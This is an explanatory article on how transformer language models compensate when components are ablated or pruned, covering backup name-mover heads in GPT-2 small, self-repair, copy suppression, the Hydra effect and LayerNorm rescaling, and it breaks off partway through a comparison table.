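# Iterative pruning in transformers and the backup components that take over a pruned task

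## Components, tasks and the ways of removing a part

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. It consists of many thousands of small parts, and researchers remove parts for two purposes. Some want to learn what a part does by seeing what the model fails to do without it. Others want to remove an ability, such as writing code, and keep the rest. Permanently removing parts of a trained model is called pruning. Both purposes assume that a model will get worse at a task when it loses the part that performs it.

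In one well-studied case that assumption nearly fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". Three of the model's 144 attention heads (parts that carry information from one word to another) copy the name to the output. They also copy names in general. In a test on single names, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Yet when the researchers disabled all three heads at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small effect for the same three heads. There, the right name led by 2.57 points, and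 removing the heads changed that lead by 0.28, or about 11%. Other heads, which do not normally supply the name, had made up most of the loss.

Two claims from 2023 apply this observation to pruning. The first is that anyone who wants to remove an ability should prune in repeated rounds, because a "backup" part often takes over the task once the original part is gone. The second is that the separability of two abilities, meaning how much of one can be removed without harming the other, is somewhat continuous. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give the backup argument as one of their reasons for pruning in rounds, and they describe the loss of ability in their models as fairly continuous in the number of neurons removed. Testing either claim requires some care in choosing what to remove, what to put in its place and how to measure the damage.

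### The residual stream and the parts that add to it

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Experimenters on the Mary-and-John task therefore measure the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

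The route from tokens to logits is, for the most part, a long addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description that most later work uses. At each position in the text the model holds a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. At the end the stream is

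$$r = C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n$$

where each $C_i$ is the output of one component and the starting representation counts as a component too. A component can be an attention head, a single neuron or a whole layer: anything that adds its output to the sum.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, reads from the stream at those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds a transformed version of what it read to the stream at the current position. The three name-copying heads act at the last word of the sentence, where they put an average weight of 0.59 on the name that should come next. All the heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so an experimenter can remove one without affecting the others in that layer.

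Feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) work on one position at a time. Such a layer computes

$$f(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $z$ is the stream as the layer receives it and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, in some models one that turns every negative number into zero. The formula is easier to read one neuron at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through $\sigma$ and gets its activation; it then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. There are a great many neurons. In five models of two to four billion parameters, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

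Whether two tasks can be separated can depend on the size of the components removed, so a claim about separating them means little unless it specifies that size. Li and Subramani picked out the components that mattered most for each of six tasks and disabled them. With whole heads and feed-forward layers, disabling a task's own set hurt that task about as much as disabling the set chosen for an unrelated task. With neurons, disabling a task's own set hurt it far more than disabling an unrelated task's set.

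Components' contributions to the logits do not simply add, because the model applies LayerNorm before turning the stream into logits. LayerNorm essentially divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's size. Many newer models use a close relative, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries. Removing a component changes the size of the stream and therefore $S$, so the contribution of every other component grows or shrinks slightly even if its output has not changed.

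### Direct effect and total effect

If one holds $S$ fixed at the value it had in the intact run, the logit of the correct next token splits, apart from a constant, into one term for each component:

$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot C_1}{S} + \frac{w \cdot C_2}{S} + \dots + \frac{w \cdot C_n}{S}$$

Here $w$ is the direction in the stream that the model's last matrix associates with that token. Each term is the direct effect of its component, which is the amount the component's own output adds to the score of the right answer, excluding its influence through later components. The total effect is the change in that score when an experimenter replaces the component's output and reruns everything after it on the altered stream.

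*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a numerical example. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, so removing it would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else in the model responded. When the experimenter removes the head and lets the later components run, the logit drops by only 0.2. The later components now add 0.3 more than they did before, and the literature calls this 0.3 self-repair. Someone who looked only at the total effect would underestimate the head's contribution in the intact model by more than half.

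A component can also have a small direct effect and a large total effect. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues traced write almost nothing that directly favours "Mary". They steer the name-copying heads away from "John", and removing them makes the answer worse because the copying heads then put more weight on "John".

One would expect that second pattern to be common, since removing a part should both subtract its contribution and disrupt whatever relied on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, removing one whole layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. For most statements and most layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Early layers behaved as expected, with large total effects and hardly any direct ones. Rushing and Nanda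 then tested single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, and again found many heads whose total effect was smaller than their direct effect. So the Mary-and-John result is not limited to one sentence pattern, although the gap between the two measures varied widely on individual tokens.

### What to put in place of the missing output

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run to see what changes. The replacement has to be some vector, and the choice of vector matters more than it appears to.

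Zero ablation, the most literal way to remove a component, replaces its output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, later components may depend on that constant, so removing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. They got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps what is constant across those texts and removes what varies. For a name-copying head, it preserves the information that the output is a name but removes which name it is. The choice of reference texts also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer.

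The third common choice is resample ablation, also called activation patching. The experimenter overwrites the component's output with one saved from a run on a different text (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*), so the substitute is a vector that the component actually produces. A single substitute gives erratic results, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative texts for each removal.

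All of these methods can do damage that has little to do with the information lost. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate deletion, where the model loses information it needed, from spoofing, where the substitute gives later components false or inconsistent information. If a head that normally writes "Mary" is made to write "Alice", the model loses the right name and later components receive a wrong one. To estimate how much damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant vector that hurts the model least and compared it with other substitutes on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By that estimate, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came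 from using zeros as the substitute rather than from losing the component's information.

The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less in newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared models' accuracy losses on grammatical tests under the two methods. The losses correlated at 0.988 or above in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activation is close to zero, so both methods substitute nearly the same vector, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. General ability fell by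 about 1% either way. Li and Subramani also repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

The agreement is not universal. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, tried mean ablation in a pilot and found that it barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore used zeros, and treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model depends on those heads when they are removed entirely. Awkwardly, much of the early evidence on backups comes from GPT-2, the model in which the choice of substitute matters most.

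### Ablation and pruning

An ablation lasts for one run and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas pruning changes the model itself. Pochinkov and Schoots delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its input weights, output weights and bias to zero. The pruned model then computes exactly what the original would compute with the same neurons zero-ablated in every run. Results from zero ablation, including the effects of spoofing, therefore carry over to pruning most directly. A researcher studying what a neuron does has reason to discount damage from spoofing, but that damage still affects the pruned model.

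How an ability survives also depends on the way parts are removed. In an ablation experiment, any compensation happens within one run, as components with fixed weights respond to a changed residual stream. In repeated pruning without further training, a researcher removes some neurons, measures the remaining ones again and may find that different neurons now matter for the task. If the model trains further after pruning, its weights change and it can relearn the ability, so relearning doesn't show that a replacement existed before pruning.

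### How a dataset stands in for a task

Experiments use a collection of texts to represent an ability such as coding, because nobody can point to the ability itself inside a model. The forget set contains texts for the ability to be removed, and the retain set contains texts for the abilities to be kept. Pochinkov and Schoots represented coding with a large body of program code from GitHub, and everything else with The Pile, a general text collection. The sets can also be swapped to remove general text and keep code. Separating Python from code in many programming languages is harder because the forget and retain sets closely resemble each other.

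The score on each set is usually some measure of next-token prediction, such as the share of tokens for which the model's top choice is correct. This measures the ability only loosely, because much of a program consists of brackets, indentation and repeated variable names, which a model can predict without being able to write code that runs. The two sets also overlap. About 10% of The Pile is code, and Pochinkov and Schoots filtered out the documents labelled as coming from GitHub but not all the other code. They expect that more thorough filtering would have made the two abilities look slightly more separable. The code set also contains English comments, which a model that has lost its English will predict badly.

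Narrow datasets avoid some of this. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, so little besides the names varied within each template. But they warn that components are more likely to look redundant on a narrow dataset than on the model's full training data. A head that seems to be only a backup for predicting "Mary" may have a regular function on other text.

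## What counts as a backup component

The term "backup" comes from work on completing the Mary-and-John sentences, a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification. John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. To find the right name, a model can identify the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

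Wang and colleagues traced roughly this procedure to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers call such a set of components, with the connections between them, a circuit. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. The four heads that steer the name-copying heads away from "John" carry this information, including the position of the first "John", to the last word. The three name-copying heads, called name movers in the paper, then output "Mary". The position matters more than the name itself. When the researchers changed the signal to point to Mary's position instead of John's, the model went from favouring "Mary" by 3.55 to favouring "John" by 0.99.

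The primary components for the task are the three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counting from zero. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to instead of raising it.

### How the backup heads came to light

Most kinds of head in this circuit come in several copies, and Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers to check that they had not missed any. Performance barely dropped, so they repeated the measurement that had led them to the name movers, this time on the damaged model. It estimates a head's direct effect by replacing the head's output with one from a sentence containing three unrelated names, while keeping every other head's output fixed. Several heads that had added only slightly to the lead before were now the main contributors.

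Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers. To qualify, a head had to affect the lead by more than 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and it could not already belong to another group. The second rule excluded some of the heads that carry John's position, although they also contributed directly after the removal.

The eight backup heads also behaved differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 looked much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 favoured "John", and head 9.7 attended to the second "John".

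An account of the intact model can leave out the backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backups or the two opposing heads, and its lead for "Mary" was within 0.1 of the full model's. The omission became apparent only when they removed more parts from both, and the full model kept much more of its lead than the smaller circuit did.

### What the backups add

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 and measured direct effects before and after. They used zero ablation instead of mean ablation and a single sentence template instead of 15, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives contributions to the right name's lead over the wrong one.

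| | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three primary heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Final lead of the right name | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The rows for the heads do not add up exactly to the last row because feed-forward layers and the starting representation also contribute. The table still shows that the model changed a lot internally while its output changed little. The eight backups supply only about half of the compensation, and heads outside the list supply the rest.

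Rushing and Nanda give the standard measure of this compensation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when an experimenter ablates a head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in that head's own direct effect. For the earlier example of a head that contributed 0.5, the formula gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The formula also applies to the difference between two names' logits. For the three primaries it gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so the rest of the model made up for about 89% of their contribution.

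If a head has a positive direct effect and self-repair is negative, later components do worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. Self-repair can also exceed the head's original direct effect, in which case the model predicts the right token more strongly after losing the head. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was only partial on average over ordinary text.

For a given task and set of primary components, a backup component is one whose contribution to the task grows when an experimenter removes those primaries. Identifying one requires measuring individual components. Self-repair is a total over everything that happens after the ablated head, so a positive value doesn't show that a backup exists. LayerNorm rescaling alone can produce some self-repair.

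Head 10.6 is a typical backup. Its direct effect on the lead rose from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 after Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads, while a randomly chosen head stayed near 0.01. The increase of 0.14 is about an eighth of the total increase across all eight backups, so no single head took over the task. In the intact model, head 10.6 already put an attention weight of 0.29 on the right name but added little to that name's score.

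"Dormant" is therefore relative. One backup may contribute almost nothing in the intact model, but the eight together contributed 0.57, more than a fifth of the lead. Removing all eight while leaving the primaries in place lowered the lead by 0.30, slightly more than the 0.28 lost by removing the primaries. Total effects alone don't show which group was primary, but direct effects do, averaging 0.84 for a primary head and 0.07 for a backup.

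When Gong and colleagues removed both groups together, the lead fell by 1.30, compared with a total of 0.67 when they removed the eleven heads one at a time. Each group had been making up for the loss of the other. Removing all eleven still left about half of the lead, which is further evidence that the list of eight does not include everything that can supply the right name.

### Overdetermination and preemption

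Ablation applies a test for causes that the philosopher David Lewis developed in the 1970s, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why this test can fail when causes are redundant. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. The test then implies that neither throw mattered. This is overdetermination, in which several causes act together and each is enough by itself.

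Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. The terms are not entirely settled. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) treats as standard a usage in which overdetermination covers causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. Taken alone, that definition would also cover Suzy's early rock. Mueller uses overdetermination more narrowly, so that it differs from preemption in what the second cause does while the first is present.

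Mueller classes backup heads as preemption. While the primary is active, something in the model cancels the difference the backup would make, and when the primary is gone, the backup produces the effect. Mueller adds that a simple ablation would reveal the primary but not the backup. The rock example and the evidence from GPT-2 small suggest that a simple ablation can miss the primary. The bottle still breaks when Suzy doesn't throw, and removing the name movers from GPT-2 small barely changed the answer. Wang and colleagues had found the name movers by measuring direct effects with the other heads held fixed, so that nothing else could compensate.

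Two heads that always work in parallel are easier to find, because the residual stream adds their outputs together. If each adds 1 to a score, removing one lowers the score by 1. Neither is a backup for the other, because the remaining head's contribution doesn't grow. Removing one of two parallel parts has little effect only if something later in the model saturates. In Mueller's example, either of two earlier neurons can push a later neuron close to its maximum, so the second adds very little. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that parallel causes in neural networks usually add up. Wang and colleagues also thought that training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules.

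An experiment can distinguish preemption from parallel work by preventing the suspected backup from responding. After removing the primaries, Gong and colleagues held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. This suggests that at least some of the eight had been responding to the loss, but a comparison with random heads weakens the evidence. Freezing eight random heads lowered the lead by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four samples of prompts. Freezing eight heads that the researchers picked by how much their importance grew, without using the old labels, lowered it by 0.90. Only four of those heads were on the original list.

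Heads 9.0 and 9.7, two of the original eight backups, produce the same output whether or not the primary heads are present. They are in the same layer as two of the primaries and one layer before the third. Heads in a layer run in parallel, so both read the residual stream before any primary has added to it. Their effect on the answer can still change, because the final normalisation may rescale their output and later feed-forward layers may process it differently. But because their output stays fixed, they fit the description of a parallel component better than that of a dormant one.

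The heads that do respond become more important gradually as the primaries weaken. Gong and colleagues weakened the primaries in steps and measured how much the lead fell when they then removed a single backup. The average drop was 0.047 with the primaries at full strength, 0.076 at half strength and 0.104 with the primaries gone, so the backups' importance rose almost in proportion to the damage. Preemption fairly describes the direction of this change, but here it happens by degrees, not all at once as the story of the rocks might suggest.

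Mueller argues that overdetermination and preemption are still problems when components have graded rather than all-or-nothing effects. Researchers usually convert graded effects into a list of components that are in or out, and both problems apply to that list. The 2% cut-off for backup name movers is an example of this conversion.

### Heads that oppose the answer less

A head's contribution can also grow because the head lowers the right answer's score less than it did before. If its direct effect moves from −1 to −0.3, the right answer's lead grows by 0.7, just as it would if a dormant head went from 0 to 0.7. In the intact model, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and reduce its score, and Wang and colleagues found that they reduced it less after the name movers were removed.

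The change depends on what these heads receive from the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced that input with input from sentences about unrelated names, and the two heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John" because no name mover was promoting "Mary". Both heads are among the 133 "other" heads in the table above, so they probably account for some of the compensation that does not come from the eight backups.

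Pruning a backup after the primary components should hurt performance on the task, whereas pruning a head that still lowers the right answer's score, but by less than before, should tend to improve it.

A head's direct effect can rise because the head starts adding to the right answer or because it subtracts less from it, and the size of the rise doesn't distinguish the two cases. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by this rise, head 10.7 repeatedly appeared among the top eight. A stricter definition would also require a backup to add to the right answer after the removal. Head 10.7 would still be a borderline case, because Wang and colleagues found that its effect became positive once the name movers were removed.

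Relearning is easier to tell apart from backup behaviour, because all these measurements leave the weights fixed.

### A role on a task

Backup heads seem to belong to a family of heads that can all copy names, some of which contribute much more than others on the Mary-and-John sentences. This description fits the evidence better than the idea, suggested by the word "backup", that they are a separate kind of component held in reserve.

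Gong and colleagues found signs of such a family without removing any heads. In the intact model, the eight backups already put an average attention weight of 0.19 on the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. The researchers then looked for heads that both attend to the right name and have weights that map a name back to itself. Of these, the three with the largest direct effects were the three primaries. Five others contributed weakly, including three from the original list of backups and two new ones, 11.1 and 11.6. After the researchers removed the primaries, the direct effect of these weak contributors rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers.

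A head's weights also allow it to do more than one job. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) worked out what heads do without first choosing a task sentence. From each head's weights, they computed a table of how strongly attending to one token would raise the score of any other. They then checked the table against lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, or names paired with themselves. Heads often implemented several of these relations, and heads in smaller models tended to implement more.

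These scores predicted behaviour well. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's score for name copying correlated at 0.95 with how often the head promoted a name that appeared in a short sentence the model read. A head's ability to copy names can therefore be read from the weights, and the head has this ability whether or not an experimenter has removed another head.

The eight backups probably move names in ordinary text as well, but the evidence is indirect. Gong and colleagues measured attention only on the task's sentences, and Elhelo and Geva's method shows what a head can do but doesn't measure how much it contributes to the predictions in a given text. A direct test would measure the backups' direct effects on ordinary text containing names. Rushing and Nanda found that a head's large direct effects tend to fall on a small share of tokens, which gives some reason to expect that the test would succeed.

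Similar heads can play opposite roles. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model, that lowers the score of a name it attends to, much as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do. The head in GPT-2 medium attends to the wrong name, so it helps the model choose the right one.

A component is a backup only relative to a task and a set of primary components. A head that is a backup on the forget set may be a primary component on the retain set, and pruning it to remove the forget-set task would then damage an ability the model was supposed to keep.

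## Why other components compensate when one is removed

Because an ablation leaves the weights unchanged, a later component can change its output only if the residual stream it reads has changed. A head that can perform the removed component's function may start to do so, or a component that had been counteracting the removed one may do so less. The correct answer's score can also recover without any component changing its output, because LayerNorm rescales the whole stream. These effects can all occur in a single run.

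### Heads that take over the job

Rushing and Nanda describe how a takeover might work. An early component writes a signal into the residual stream that a task, such as copying a name, remains to be done. Several later heads can do it. The earliest of them responds to the signal, does the task and writes a second signal that the task is complete, which stops the other heads from doing it too. When an experimenter ablates that earliest head, the first signal stays in the stream but the second is never written, so the next capable head does the task.

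McGrath and colleagues reduce the idea to a toy formula. An input signal $u$ reaches a first component, whose output $x$ normally equals $u$. The model's output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is the response of a second component:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the first component is intact, it contributes $u$ and the second contributes nothing, so the output is $u + 0$. When an experimenter sets the first component's output $x$ to zero, the second contributes $u$ instead, and the total is unchanged at $0 + u$. To compensate this way, the second component needs the original request and some evidence of whether the first component has acted.

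The backup name movers in GPT-2 small seem to receive both the information they need to copy names and a signal that suppresses copying. Rushing and Nanda took the residual stream as the primary heads receive it and fed it to the backup heads in later layers, which is equivalent to zero-ablating everything in between. The backup heads began copying names. The information they need is therefore already in the stream before the primary heads run, and something the intervening layers write suppresses them. The experiment can't identify the source of the suppression because it removes the output of every component in those layers.

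*Copy Suppression* gives evidence from the weights that the primary heads themselves are responsible. It combines the matrix through which a name mover writes to the residual stream with the matrix that determines where a later head attends, and finds that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. The completion signal in Rushing and Nanda's account would require this effect.

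The signal that suppresses the backups must lie mainly in some part of the name movers' output other than the part that raises the score for "Mary". The researchers removed the part that points in the direction for "Mary" and passed the edited output to the later heads. If that part had been suppressing the backups, they should have become more active, but most of them barely changed. The researchers did not identify which other part carries the signal.

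### Suppressors with less to suppress

The second mechanism is better understood, largely through one head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small. It is one of the two heads that lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model, and *Copy Suppression* describes what it does on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which helps the correct word, "war".

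The head's weights support this description. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the residual stream predicts a token, the weights favour attending to that token over all others in 95.72% of cases. Ablating everything the head does except this behaviour preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

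Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the suppressing head depends on an earlier prediction. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head has less to suppress. The researchers measured each later component's share of the repair as the rise in its contribution divided by the total rise across all later components. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39%. Gong and colleagues reported in 2026 that the eight backup heads supplied about half of the compensation. The two experiments used different ablations, so the shares can't be added, but both mechanisms matter on this task.

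The suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have lowered reaches head 11.10 at full strength, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual.

Feed-forward layers also contain suppressors. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers often lower the logit of the model's most likely next token, an effect they call erasure, and lower it less when the attention layer promoting that token is removed. Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons and named its disappearance anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula for self-repair gives 0.7, which is the head's direct effect of 1.0 minus that drop.

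No component has taken over in this example, so pruning again would not uncover a replacement. In the intact model, the head and its suppressor together contributed only 0.3, so the drop of 0.3 is arguably a fair measure of the head's importance. The common claim that a single ablation understates a component's importance fits backup heads much better than anti-erasure.

The example works only if the neuron responds to the head. If an earlier component drove both, ablating the head would leave the neuron's −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

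A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens on which a chosen head had its largest direct effect and ranked the neurons of the final feed-forward layer by how much each one compensated. In Llama-7B, whose feed-forward layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of those tokens. However, the top neuron changes from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly in both directions and their effects largely cancelled out, so a short list of anti-erasure neurons describes only part of the layer's response.

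### A response in proportion to the damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of suppression explains self-repair in general. In their view, later components constantly suppress an earlier component's effect, and ablating the earlier component stops that suppression without switching anything on.

They tested this on four models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the total effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so each of these core neurons had one activation for the true version and another for the false version. The researchers set a core neuron to points on the line between those two values instead of deleting it.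 They label each point with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is the midpoint, at which the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 is the activation for the opposite statement.

At each dose they measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on should stay flat until the damage passes some threshold. Most contributions instead followed a straight line,

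$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is the strength of its response to the core neuron. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those the slope was negative, meaning that they contributed more as the core signal weakened. The researchers call these counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range, although Ahmad and colleagues accept that some other smooth curve might fit as well. The weights also gave some indication of which components would respond. The more closely the direction written by the core neuron matched the directions a later component reads, the stronger the response tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82.

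This is good evidence for a gradual response, and it fits the steady rise in the backups' importance that Gong and colleagues saw as they weakened the name movers. It is weaker evidence that all compensation comes from heads that stop opposing the right answer, because any head with a negative slope counts as a "counterweight". Gong and colleagues measured a rise in direct effect from 0.07 to 0.21 for backup head 10.6. If a head's contribution rose by the same amount when the signal disappeared, the formula would give it an own contribution of 0.21 and a slope of −0.14. It would count as a counterweight although it never opposed the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads on the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, but this doesn't show how many were suppressors and how many were backups.

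### LayerNorm enlarges what is left

Removing a component usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller factor, $S'$ instead of $S$, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. If no other component changes its output, the new logit is $(S/S')$ times the sum of the old logit and the change in direct effect. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda use:

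$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The logits here are measured from their average over the whole vocabulary, since otherwise a logit's absolute size would mean nothing.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so LayerNorm's rescaling offsets 0.29 of the loss without any other component changing its output. A ratio of about 1.034 would cancel the loss, and a larger one would make the logit rise.

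Removing a head that strongly promotes the right token tends to shrink the stream, because other components have usually written in the same direction. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. In Pythia models, the heads and the feed-forward layer of one layer work in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. Even so, zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit, although that head had been promoting the token.

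Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm repaired about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they present the average as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

In later studies, normalisation explains much less of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The choice of score is probably part of the reason. Rescaling acts on a whole logit, which may be 15, but experiments on the Mary-and-John sentences use the difference between two names' logits, which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. With the same ratio of 1.02 and the same loss of 0.5, LayerNorm would add back only 0.06 to that difference.

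### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although they note that sometimes only one head in a model grows in importance. They ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at a time in the Chinchilla model, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

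In the study's worked examples, ablating an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute much more. The other attention layers hardly changed, and several feed-forward layers opposed the answer less. Across all prompts, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated attention layer was in the middle of the model. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the compensation there came from feed-forward layers suppressing the answer less, rather than from another component taking over the task. Attention layers played a larger part when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

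Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic change because it removes many heads at once. Rushing and Nanda expected cleaner results from ablating single heads, but did not get them. They found partial repair for many heads in later layers, in models of several sizes and families, and its extent varied enormously from token to token. For a single head, the model might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the entire loss on another. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% repair for late heads, could be right.

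Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair exactly into its sources. They returned to the Mary-and-John sentences and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. Their accounting is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution lost with the ablated heads and $H$ is the fall in the right name's lead. $R$ is the release of copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, ablating the ten strongest heads set off 0.97 of repair. The other heads and layers supplied 0.51 of that and released suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

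They then compared six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. Ten heads matter more in some models than in others, so they made the comparison at an equal loss of direct contribution, usually 0.5.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
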